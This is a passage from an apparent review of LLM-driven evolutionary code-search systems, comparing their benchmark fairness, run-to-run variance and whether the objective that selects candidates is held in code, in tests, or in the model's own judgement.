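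*CVEvolve* (2026), a system that develops algorithms for processing scientific data, had an error of 0.12 on held-out data, compared with 0.23 and 0.50 for two rival systems. Its developers ran the rivals until they stopped improving, which is fairer than stopping them early. But CVEvolve also let its model inspect the data, make visualisations and write evaluation code within each round, so its advantage can't be credited to evolution alone. Land's system differs from a single GPT-5.2 answer in even more ways, since it adds other models, pictures, code and judges, and costs about twenty times as much.

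Chance is another problem, because one lucky edit early in a run can affect everything that follows. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) ran each version of its system three times for this reason, but three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary.

A controlled comparison would keep the model, grader and budget the same and change only whether the next round starts from selected candidates. Zhang and colleagues come close by comparing a single chain of rewrites with independently generated programs, but each rewrite starts from the latest draft rather than a selected one.

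### Where the objective sits

Some of these loops keep the objective in code, while others leave it to the model.

| Loop | What selects candidates | What holds the objective |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code, using scores | The user's scoring function |
| Scattered Forest Search | Code, using test results | The tests, which the model usually writes |
| Search within one prompt | The model, by choosing lines to build on; code decides when to stop | The user's examples |
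| OpenDeepThink | Code, using the model's comparisons | The judging prompt and the network's interpretation of it |
| ByteDance's system | Code, using the model's verdicts | The judging prompt and weights trained to predict test results |
| A model revising code by itself | The model | The user's request and the network's interpretation of it |

AlphaEvolve has the clearest separation between generating programs and evaluating them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that the system cannot modify its evaluation function. But users can have a model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity, so part of the objective can depend on that model's judgement.

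OpenDeepThink's code fixes how many solutions survive, but has no way of telling a good one from a bad one.

In Land's system, GPT-5.2 or Gemini produced some of the candidates by running a loop in its own text. The model wrote a program, ran it on the example grids, revised it in response to the mismatches and decided when to stop. The code's output provided an outside check but, as with the grades in a list of café names, no rule required the model to keep the best-performing version.
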